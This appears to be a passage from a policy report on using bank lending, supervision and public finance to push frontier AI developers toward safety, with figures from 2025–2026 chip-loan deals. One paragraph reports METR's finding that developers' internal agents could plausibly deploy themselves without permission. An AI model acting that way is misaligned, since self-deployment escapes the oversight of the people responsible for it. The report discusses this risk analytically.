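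The Fed's board approved those reforms in September by six votes to one. The Fed will average each bank's results over two years and ask for public comment every year on the test's scenarios and models (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Outsiders could use the comment period to propose a scenario in which a government shuts down a leading AI model and several data-centre tenants stop paying. If the Fed adopted it, banks would have to find out which of their loans depend on which developer.

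The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of July 2026 already includes a scenario in which investors lose faith in AI profits. US shares fall by 45% over six quarters, the extra interest that companies pay compared with safe borrowers rises by 3.5 percentage points, and British output drops by 2.2 percentage points. Banks had withstood worse in the 2024 and 2025 stress tests. However, government bond markets kept working in the scenario, and the Bank warned that the damage could have been greater if they had not.

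The Bank of England was more worried by November, when its *Financial Stability Report* called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

None of this work calls for banks to check how safely a borrower or tenant develops its models. When supervisors discuss dangerous models, they treat them as a threat to banks' own computers. The ECB told every bank it supervises to submit a cyber defence plan for risks from frontier AI by the end of October. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, told the G20 in August that frontier AI risks "will not respect national borders", as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *New AI models pose risk to global financial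 system*.

The Bank of England has looked at model safety in some detail. Its July report drew on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and on METR's finding that leading developers' internal agents plausibly had the means to deploy themselves without permission, though not robustly. The report concluded that banks should find and repair software flaws faster. In November the Bank went a little further and linked recent trouble in "aligning and controlling" AI agents to threats to financial stability.

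That connection could support a safety condition on grounds of systemic risk. If a badly controlled model could disrupt payments at many banks at once, a supervisor would not have to show that any particular loan would go unpaid. But the Bank also has a duty to support growth, which weighs against such a condition. As part of that duty, it is looking for obstacles to long-term investment that it can help remove, and it says British data centres could be among the projects that benefit.

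### Developers as suppliers to banks

Financial regulators may find it easier to reach a developer through the services it sells to banks than through the money it borrows. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets financial authorities oversee technology companies on which the financial sector depends. The authorities can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A company that refuses to cooperate can face daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks suspend use of its services.

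The authorities' first list, in November 2025, named 19 suppliers. It included the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no independent frontier developer. Britain has a similar law for "critical third parties".

These laws would let a supervisor examine a developer directly, whereas a loan covenant allows such scrutiny only if the developer agrees to it. The laws cover the security and continuity of services to financial firms. A supervisor could therefore reasonably ask what stops an AI agent from misusing a bank's passwords, but it would have no remit to ask whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon.

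### The climate precedent

With climate change, supervisors have already tested how far they can stretch a mandate to protect banks. They justified their interest by citing physical risk, meaning that floods and fires can destroy a borrower's property, and transition risk, meaning that new laws or technologies can ruin a borrower's business. Sudden restrictions on AI models would resemble transition risk.

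In October 2023 the Fed, the FDIC and the OCC published principles for banks with more than $100 billion of assets. Under the principles, boards should understand the bank's climate risks, and managers should consider those risks when lending and test them under different scenarios. The agencies said they were neither prohibiting nor discouraging loans to any type of customer. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, had said that January that the Fed would not be a "climate policymaker". The Fed also ran a trial climate exercise with six of the largest banks, which had no effect on their capital requirements.

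Critics saw this as climate policy in disguise. They pointed out that banks would be repaid on most current loans long before the worst warming arrived, so warming posed little danger to their solvency. Supporters answered that storms already destroy collateral and that a new law can make a power station worthless within a few years. The objection about timing is weaker for AI, because a government could restrict a model well before Anthropic's five-year chip lease ends. But banks have almost no data on AI shutdowns, compared with decades of data on floods.

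The OCC withdrew from the principles in March 2025, and all three agencies rescinded them that October, about two years after publishing them. The agencies said existing rules already required banks to manage every material risk, and that the principles might distract banks from other risks. They acted without a court ruling against the principles or a vote in Congress, and a new administration could cancel guidance on AI safety just as easily.

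But the agencies reason that banks must manage every material risk, so an examiner reviewing a particular loan file can still ask about the developer's safety practices, provided the bank could lose a material sum.

### American limits on pressure through banks

Officials' use of banks against lawful businesses is an especially sensitive legal issue in the US, in large part because of Operation Choke Point, which the Justice Department began in 2013. Prosecutors investigated banks and payment companies that served fraudulent merchants. The FDIC had separately listed about 30 kinds of merchant it associated with high-risk activity, including payday lenders and sellers of guns and ammunition. Many of these businesses were legal, and some said their banks had dropped them under pressure from officials. The FDIC removed the list in 2014, and the Justice Department ended the operation in 2017.

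The Supreme Court set a constitutional limit in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in 2018, Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, urged banks and insurers to consider the reputational risk of dealing with gun-promotion groups. The National Rifle Association alleged that she had also privately offered to overlook unrelated violations at Lloyd's of London if it stopped insuring such groups. All nine justices held that, if this was true, she had violated the association's freedom of speech. They added that she was free to criticise it and to pursue real breaches of insurance law. An appeals court later found her immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

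The department's RAISE Act office will face the same limit. If it quietly told insurers to drop a developer whose chief executive had attacked the Act, the developer could rely on *Vullo*. A published rule barring insurers from covering any developer that had skipped required tests would be much easier to defend, because it would penalise developers for their conduct regardless of what they had said.

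In August 2025 President Trump signed an order against "politicized or unlawful debanking", which includes restricting a customer's access to banking because of political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the bank disfavours for political reasons. The order required regulators to remove reputation risk from their guidance and to find and penalise banks that had engaged in such debanking. The three main agencies had already announced that they would stop examining banks for reputation risk. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed a rule that would also bar their staff from pressing banks to drop customers because of reputation risk.

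In December 2025 the OCC published preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had made inappropriate distinctions between lawful businesses, partly through their environmental policies. The businesses affected included oil and gas companies, coal miners and firearms makers. A bank that refused to serve any frontier AI developer could expect the same criticism, because training a model is lawful. It would be safer if it applied a condition loan by loan and justified it by the risk of default.

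Some states have gone further. Under a 2023 Florida law, a bank engages in an unsafe practice if it refuses a customer for any reason that is not "quantitative, impartial, and risk-based". A safety certificate could probably meet that standard if the bank had estimated how certification affected losses, but a general worry about AI could not. Texas laws passed in 2021 barred many state and local contracts with companies that boycotted the energy industry or discriminated against the firearms industry. A business group challenged the energy law in federal court in 2024 on free-speech grounds.

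These laws can be costly to the states that pass them. After five large banks stopped underwriting Texas municipal bonds, the economists Daniel Garrett and Ivan Ivanov estimated that public borrowers would pay an extra $300 million to $500 million in interest on the about $32 billion raised in the first eight months. The Texas laws do not mention AI, but a state that wanted more data centres could copy them.

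### Why defenders want these limits

The main defence is that in a democracy, if an activity is dangerous enough to stop, legislators should ban or license it in public, where voters can see what they have done. An official who tells a bank that a customer looks risky can close a lawful business without a law, a hearing or a written decision. Communications between banks and their examiners are usually confidential, so the customer may never learn why it lost its loan and cannot appeal.

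Defenders also distrust reputation risk as a measure. Examiners can count capital and unpaid loans, but two examiners may disagree completely about whether a customer embarrasses a bank, so officials can pass off a political preference as a judgment about safety. Defenders think banks owe the public fair treatment in return for deposit insurance and access to the central bank.

Later governments also inherit this power. If officials can cut off gun groups from financial services, their successors can do the same to abortion clinics, which helps to explain why the American Civil Liberties Union represented the National Rifle Association in *Vullo*. Governments could misuse financial pressure on AI developers in the same way, for instance to punish a company that criticised them or to help a favoured competitor.

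These are good arguments against informal pressure, and they apply fully to a supervisor who calls a bank about a developer. They apply less to a published law that only makes lenders check for a safety certificate and lets the developer appeal. The Florida law and the August order restrain officials, but they also limit what a private bank may decide for itself. A bank that believed a developer was reckless might have to lend to it or prove with figures that its concern was justified.

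### Europe and Britain

A 2024 EU directive requires banks to plan for the financial risks from environmental, social and governance factors affecting their borrowers, and lets supervisors act if the plans are inadequate. An AI developer's weak safety oversight could plausibly count as a governance risk if it threatened the bank's money. The ECB also enforces its climate expectations, and in November 2025 it imposed penalties of €187,650 on the Spanish bank ABANCA for missing a deadline to assess its climate and environmental risks.

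Since 2020, EU rules have let banks hold about a quarter less capital against certain infrastructure loans if, among other conditions, the borrower has assessed how the project relates to environmental goals. Legislators could add an AI evaluation to these conditions for data centres that train frontier models. On the assumptions used earlier, holding a quarter less capital against a $1 billion loan would save the bank $2 million a year, or 0.2% of the loan. That might pay for an evaluation, but it would be very unlikely to persuade a developer to delay an important model.

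Britain strengthened its climate guidance for banks and insurers in December 2025, two months after US agencies rescinded theirs. Britain also has its own rules on debanking, which followed a 2023 dispute over the politician Nigel Farage's accounts at Coutts. For contracts made since April 2026, payment providers must generally give 90 days' notice and a reason before closing an account. These rules do not oblige a bank to make a loan.

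European supervisors therefore have more room than American ones to ask about AI safety, and their rules are harder to cancel where legislators have written them into law. But their reach is limited, because most frontier AI campuses are in the United States, and the ECB says that the banks it supervises play only a minor part in directly funding companies along the AI supply chain.

### Public lenders

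A government can lend on terms that serve public policy, within the law that created the programme, without having to argue that they protect some other bank. Such terms can be strict. Under the US CHIPS Act of 2022, the government can recover an entire semiconductor subsidy if the recipient significantly expands advanced chip production in China within ten years.

Export credit agencies lend money or guarantee loans to help foreign customers buy goods from the agency's home country. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have agreed on common rules for checking the environmental and social effects of larger projects, using World Bank and IFC standards as benchmarks. In 2021 the main countries that provide export credit agreed to stop supporting coal-fired power stations that do not capture their emissions. Governments can make such agreements openly, whereas private banks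 that jointly refused a class of customer would risk an antitrust case. A similar agreement could require an outside evaluation before any agency financed the export of a large AI cluster.

The US government has started to attach AI-related terms to exports. An order of July 2025 created a programme for selling complete packages of American chips, models and applications abroad, with priority access to public finance, including from the Export-Import Bank. A package must include measures to secure its AI models and systems, and must comply with export controls. These terms help prevent theft and smuggling, but they do not require tests of what a model can do.

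The Export-Import Bank could not simply add such a test. Its charter normally lets it refuse an application for non-financial reasons only if the president, or an official acting for the president, determines that refusal is in the national interest.

Development banks finance data centres in poorer countries, usually under the IFC's standards or similar ones, which do not cover dangerous models. The European Union's plans are more relevant to frontier AI. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The fund could require proof of compliance with the AI Act before granting access to the chips, so it would not need to write its own standard.

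The US Energy Department's loan programme finances power rather than computers. In November 2025 it lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft had agreed more than a year earlier to buy the reactor's electricity for 20 years. The department announced no condition on how Microsoft would use the electricity. Adding one would have been hard, because Microsoft had already signed its contract and the borrower was Constellation.

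The clearest attempt to attach model safety to public support was President Biden's January 2025 order directing agencies to lease federal sites for frontier data centres. Developers would have had to meet security standards and help evaluate the national-security implications of models developed there. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before the terms could be tested at any site.

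The US Constitution also limits the conditions a public lender can set. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required organisations to adopt a policy opposing prostitution before they could receive federal money to fight AIDS. By that reasoning, a lender could require tests of a model trained in a building it finances, but would have a weaker legal case for requiring the developer to endorse the government's views on AI.

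A developer with plenty of private offers will accept the conditions on a public loan only if the loan is cheaper. Replacing TeraWulf's $3.2 billion of debt at 7.75% with a public loan at 5.75% would save $64 million a year, so TeraWulf and its tenants should accept any safety condition that cost them less than that. The public would be paying for the condition with a subsidy that makes frontier computing cheaper. Anyone who thinks developers are already building too fast could reasonably consider that a bad trade, unless the condition prevented more harm than the extra computing made possible.

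## If some financiers refused, could developers raise the money elsewhere?

A frontier developer that lost a few lenders could usually replace them within months, at a price it could afford. Losing most of them at once would be much harder to overcome. The best available test is the lending squeeze of 2026, when large banks that already held too many AI loans cut back and borrowers had to look elsewhere. The strongest borrowers still raised the money, but some weaker ones struggled.

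### Six substitutes for a bank loan

A parent company's cash is the quickest substitute. For example, Alphabet can pay for Google DeepMind's chips as soon as its managers agree. The four largest cloud companies planned to spend about $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI’s power crunch is sending data-centre builders to the banks*. Mills (2026), in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*, estimates that about a third of AI capital spending comes from debt. The parent pays no interest on its own cash but can't use that money for anything else.

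Developers can raise a great deal by selling new shares, but more slowly. Anthropic filed a confidential draft for its share sale at the start of June and raised $81.3 billion in November, in exchange for about 5% of the company. A share sale also depends on investors' mood. Mills reports that Firmus, an AI cloud company backed by Nvidia, shelved a listing that would have valued it at more than $30 billion.

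Suppliers can offer credit as part of the sale, so the credit can arrive as fast as the chips. Anthropic's listing documents show that Broadcom promised it $42 billion of financial support and Google promised it $20 billion, according to 董, in *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！*, a Chinese account of American press reports. Broadcom's $42 billion is about the size of the bank loans it backs in Anthropic's latest chip deal, so it may be a guarantee rather than cash. A guarantee makes banks more willing to lend, but the developer still needs them. The developer probably pays for the guarantee partly through the price of the chips.

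Private credit funds can arrange very large loans within months, but they charge more than banks. The Next Web reports that Oracle's $16.3 billion data-centre financing relied on private credit after banks grew cautious. In October, Anthropic offered Blackstone a total return of more than 10% to help finance another purchase of chips (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return*). Most of Anthropic's first chip loan cost 5.75%, although Blackstone was taking more risk this time.

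Sovereign funds, which invest a state's wealth, can wait longer for a return. *The AI Race Beyond Chips* (Yu, 2026) describes MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment vehicle that closed a $49 billion fund in July. Weeks later it joined the purchase of Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Anthropic's first chip loan would have used up 70% of that fund, so even MGX could replace only part of the lost financing. Emirati investment may also depend on political concessions. In July the US Commerce Department made it easier for the United Arab Emirates to buy AI chips, and linked this to Emirati promises to invest in American AI infrastructure.

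Lenders in other countries could provide less extra money than it seems, because Japanese, Dutch and French banks already finance American data centres. Borrowers in Asia and the Pacific raised $36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December, according to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). That was 45% more than in 2025, but only slightly more than Anthropic's first chip loan. A developer that earns dollars and borrows in another currency also risks losing money when exchange rates move.

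### The squeeze of 2026

By spring, data-centre loans were pushing large banks towards their internal limits, and JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank SMBC were looking for ways to pass on the risk, according to The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*. JPMorgan and another Japanese bank, MUFG, had spent months trying to sell parts of a $38 billion loan package for Oracle-linked sites in Texas and Wisconsin. Some banks reportedly tried to sell at a discount.

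Credit became scarcer in the autumn. Mills reports that worldwide AI-related debt sales fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Comparing two months can exaggerate a trend, but The Korea Daily's *AI investment risk* (2026) also reports that US sales of securities backed by data centres were 19.9% lower in the three months to early November than a year earlier.

Some borrowers faced delays or had to change their plans. Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing, dropped a planned bond in October and took a $3.5 billion loan from Citigroup, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). 董 reports that Morgan Stanley roughly doubled the yield on about $300 million of debt for a Kansas City data centre run by Lambda, a similar company, but still found few buyers.

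Borrowing costs rose much more for weak borrowers than for strong ones. Yields on the debt of CoreWeave, one of the weaker borrowers, passed 15%. The extra interest that investors demand on hyperscalers' ten-year bonds rose by about 0.5 percentage points during the year, compared with 0.2 for strong industrial companies. Hyperscalers had nevertheless sold $296 billion of bonds by mid-November, more than the $250 billion Goldman Sachs had forecast for the whole year.

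Banks also moved loans and risks to other investors. ING offered 12 data-centre loans worth about $500 million, including debt connected to OpenAI's Stargate project, according to International Business Times' *ING Is Reportedly Selling $500 Million In Data Center Loans* (2026). Société Générale's loans brought the total on offer to up to $800 million, according to 星島日報's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026). Selling a loan changes the lender without taking money from the project, as when ING sold its Dakota Access loan in 2017.

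Barclays bought credit insurance instead. The Korea Daily reports that such policies typically cover 20% to 50% of a loan and cost 50% to 70% of what the bank expects to earn on the insured part. A bank that expected to earn $10 million on that part would keep $3 million to $5 million, but it could continue lending.

### Anthropic's second chip deal

Anthropic raised its largest loan during the squeeze. On 21 August, *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reported talks with Apollo and Blackstone. On 26 October the companies announced $63 billion of financing from Blackstone, Bank of America, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. They apparently took just over nine weeks to arrange the loan without Apollo, which had led the first deal.

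The deal almost failed. 董 reports that some banks considered leaving because they thought the pay was too low for the risk. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, negotiated with them over the final weekend and agreed to a higher interest rate and more protection against losses. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom must cover the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding lease amount and what the racks sell for. If $40 billion were outstanding and the racks sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion.

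Broadcom does not guarantee the $18 billion to $20 billion of junior debt. In the first deal, investors had lent only $4.5 billion without a guarantee. Blackstone committed $9 billion to the new junior debt, so at least one large investor was willing to take much more of Anthropic's own risk for a higher return.

The banks that won these concessions in a weekend could probably have won a safety certificate too, since it would have cost Anthropic far less, but there is no sign that any of them asked for one. They had bargaining power because several might have left together, and Anthropic might have found it hard to replace them all. Two weeks later, Reuters found some lenders reluctant to finance new deals even with a guarantee from a company such as Google.

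### Research on cutting off finance

Economists have studied what happens when investors and banks shun polluting companies. Their results differ widely.

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen examined divestment, in which investors sell the shares of companies they disapprove of. Other investors must then hold more of those shares and want a higher return, which raises the company's cost of capital. In their model, the rise is only 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025). The effect is small because socially conscious investors held less than 2% of US stock market wealth, and because the prices of "clean" and "dirty" shares moved so closely together that other investors would readily swap one for the other. Even with a trade group's much higher estimate of socially conscious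 money, the rise was 0.08 percentage points, according to Stanford GSB's *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*.

Some studies find a larger penalty. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) cites one in which companies with environmental, social and governance scores one standard deviation lower had expected returns 0.13 percentage points higher each month, or about 1.6 points a year. But this is a correlation, and companies with poor scores may be riskier in other ways.

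A higher cost of capital may also make companies behave worse. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, found that high-emission companies polluted more when their financing costs rose, while low-emission companies barely changed when theirs fell. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, they sorted US-listed companies into five groups by emissions per dollar of revenue, using data from 2002 to 2020, and tested five kinds of financial shock, such as having a lot of long-term debt fall due during the 2007 credit crisis. Hartzmark and Shue think that punishing polluters with costly finance can push them towards bankruptcy and lead them to pollute more. A developer short of cash might likewise skip safety tests to release a model sooner.

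Banks' refusals had a larger effect on coal. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (2025), Green and Vallee studied banks that promised to stop or limit lending to the industry. They scored how strict each bank's policy was, recorded when it began, and used existing lending relationships to identify the most exposed companies. An earlier version, *Can Finance Save the World?* (2023), describes this method. Exposed companies borrowed less and found few replacements for the lost loans, and their power stations were more likely to close. The 2025 paper estimates that this cut emissions by 0.62 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

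Bank policies do not always work, even in coal. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2022) studied limits on lending to companies that mine coal by removing mountaintops and found no meaningful changes.

One reason is that selling existing shares takes no money away from a company, whereas refusing to renew a loan does. A replacement lender also has to investigate the borrower first, while anyone can buy a listed share in seconds. Green and Vallée note that refusals should matter if they are widespread enough or if important obstacles keep money from moving freely through capital markets. Few lenders were eager to enter a declining industry such as coal. AI developers had more willing investors in October 2025, when orders for TeraWulf's Lake Mariner bond came to about three times the amount on sale. By November 2026, their position had moved somewhat closer to that of coal companies.

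### A higher price and a refusal

An extra percentage point of interest on Anthropic's first chip loan of $34.5 billion would cost $345 million a year while the whole debt was outstanding. Anthropic would take in that much revenue in less than two days at its third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year. The table applies the rates above to the same loan.

| Increase in the interest rate | Yearly cost | Share of annual revenue |
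|---|---|---|
| 0.0044 points (Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate) | $1.5 million | 0.002% |
| 1 point | $345 million | 0.5% |
| 4.25 points (from 5.75% to 10%) | $1.5 billion | 2.2% |
| 9.25 points (from 5.75% to 15%) | $3.2 billion | 4.7% |

Even the last increase would probably not stop Anthropic from buying chips it expected to use fully. It would also give Anthropic no reason to be more careful, unless lenders lowered the rate once the company met a safety condition.

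If nobody else provides the money, the developer has to do without the chips. If those chips would bring in $10 billion of sales a year, a six-month delay would cost $5 billion in sales, more than 14 times the yearly cost of the extra percentage point of interest. In late 2025, when the loan was almost four times Anthropic's annualised revenue, a refusal by every lender could have caused such a delay. Today Anthropic could pay the whole $34.5 billion from its share sale and have about $47 billion left, though it has many other bills to pay.

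### Smaller developers and other countries

Costly finance hurts small developers most. If a developer with $500 million of annual revenue borrowed $2 billion, each extra percentage point of interest would cost it $20 million a year, or 4% of its revenue. If it paid CoreWeave's 15% instead of 5.75%, it would owe an extra $185 million a year, or 37% of its revenue. Alphabet could avoid a lender's safety condition by spending cash, and can insure its buildings through a captive insurer. A condition that applied only to borrowers could therefore push independent developers to rent from hyperscalers or sell themselves to one, regardless of which company was more careful.

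Some computing might also move to countries without the condition. Gulf states have money to invest, and the United Arab Emirates already plans a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. Yu argues that a sovereign fund may want a domestic industry and a strategic relationship as well as a profit, so it might accept weaker safety terms in exchange. But moving is not easy. A $1 billion project in Kenya involving Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 stalled over payment guarantees and its demand for power.

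Common rules across the major markets would close part of this gap. The banks in the deals above are mostly American, European, Japanese or Singaporean, so a borrower would have far fewer lenders to choose from if those governments all required the same certificate. The rule would have to cover private credit funds too, or those funds would make the loans instead.

New US export rules show how quickly lenders respond when the same requirement applies to all of them. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send certain advanced chips to Indonesia and four other countries. AsiaOne reports that within three weeks, Citigroup, ING and other lenders were asking the Indonesian company Zankore whether it could legally receive the chips for which it had arranged a loan of up to $3.1 billion. The effort to bring in more lenders stalled, and Zankore has not drawn any of the money. Lenders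 may also require other borrowers to show a licence before drawing funds for chips.

That rule works abroad because American companies design the chips. A safety rule tied only to loans would not cover spending from Alphabet's own cash or investment by a sovereign fund outside the agreement. New lenders might also emerge to fund the developers it excluded, much as tankers without Western insurance came to carry Russian oil.

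### Before and after construction

Lenders also have the most power before construction, when the models that will run on the finished computers do not yet exist. Anthropic's second chip deal closed in October 2026, and deliveries begin in 2027. The banks plan to turn about half of their loans into bonds that last around five years. Investors could therefore still be owed money in 2032 for chips running models that nobody had tested when the banks agreed to lend.

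Refinancing gives lenders a second chance to question a developer. *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (Callanan and Seligson, 2025) reports that many construction loans fall due in three to five years, when the owner has to find new money. New lenders could then ask about the models running in the building and the developer's record since the first loan. They would have more bargaining power if credit was still scarce, and less if the developer had become profitable enough to manage without them. Anthropic's free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and investment, had already turned positive in the third quarter of 2026.
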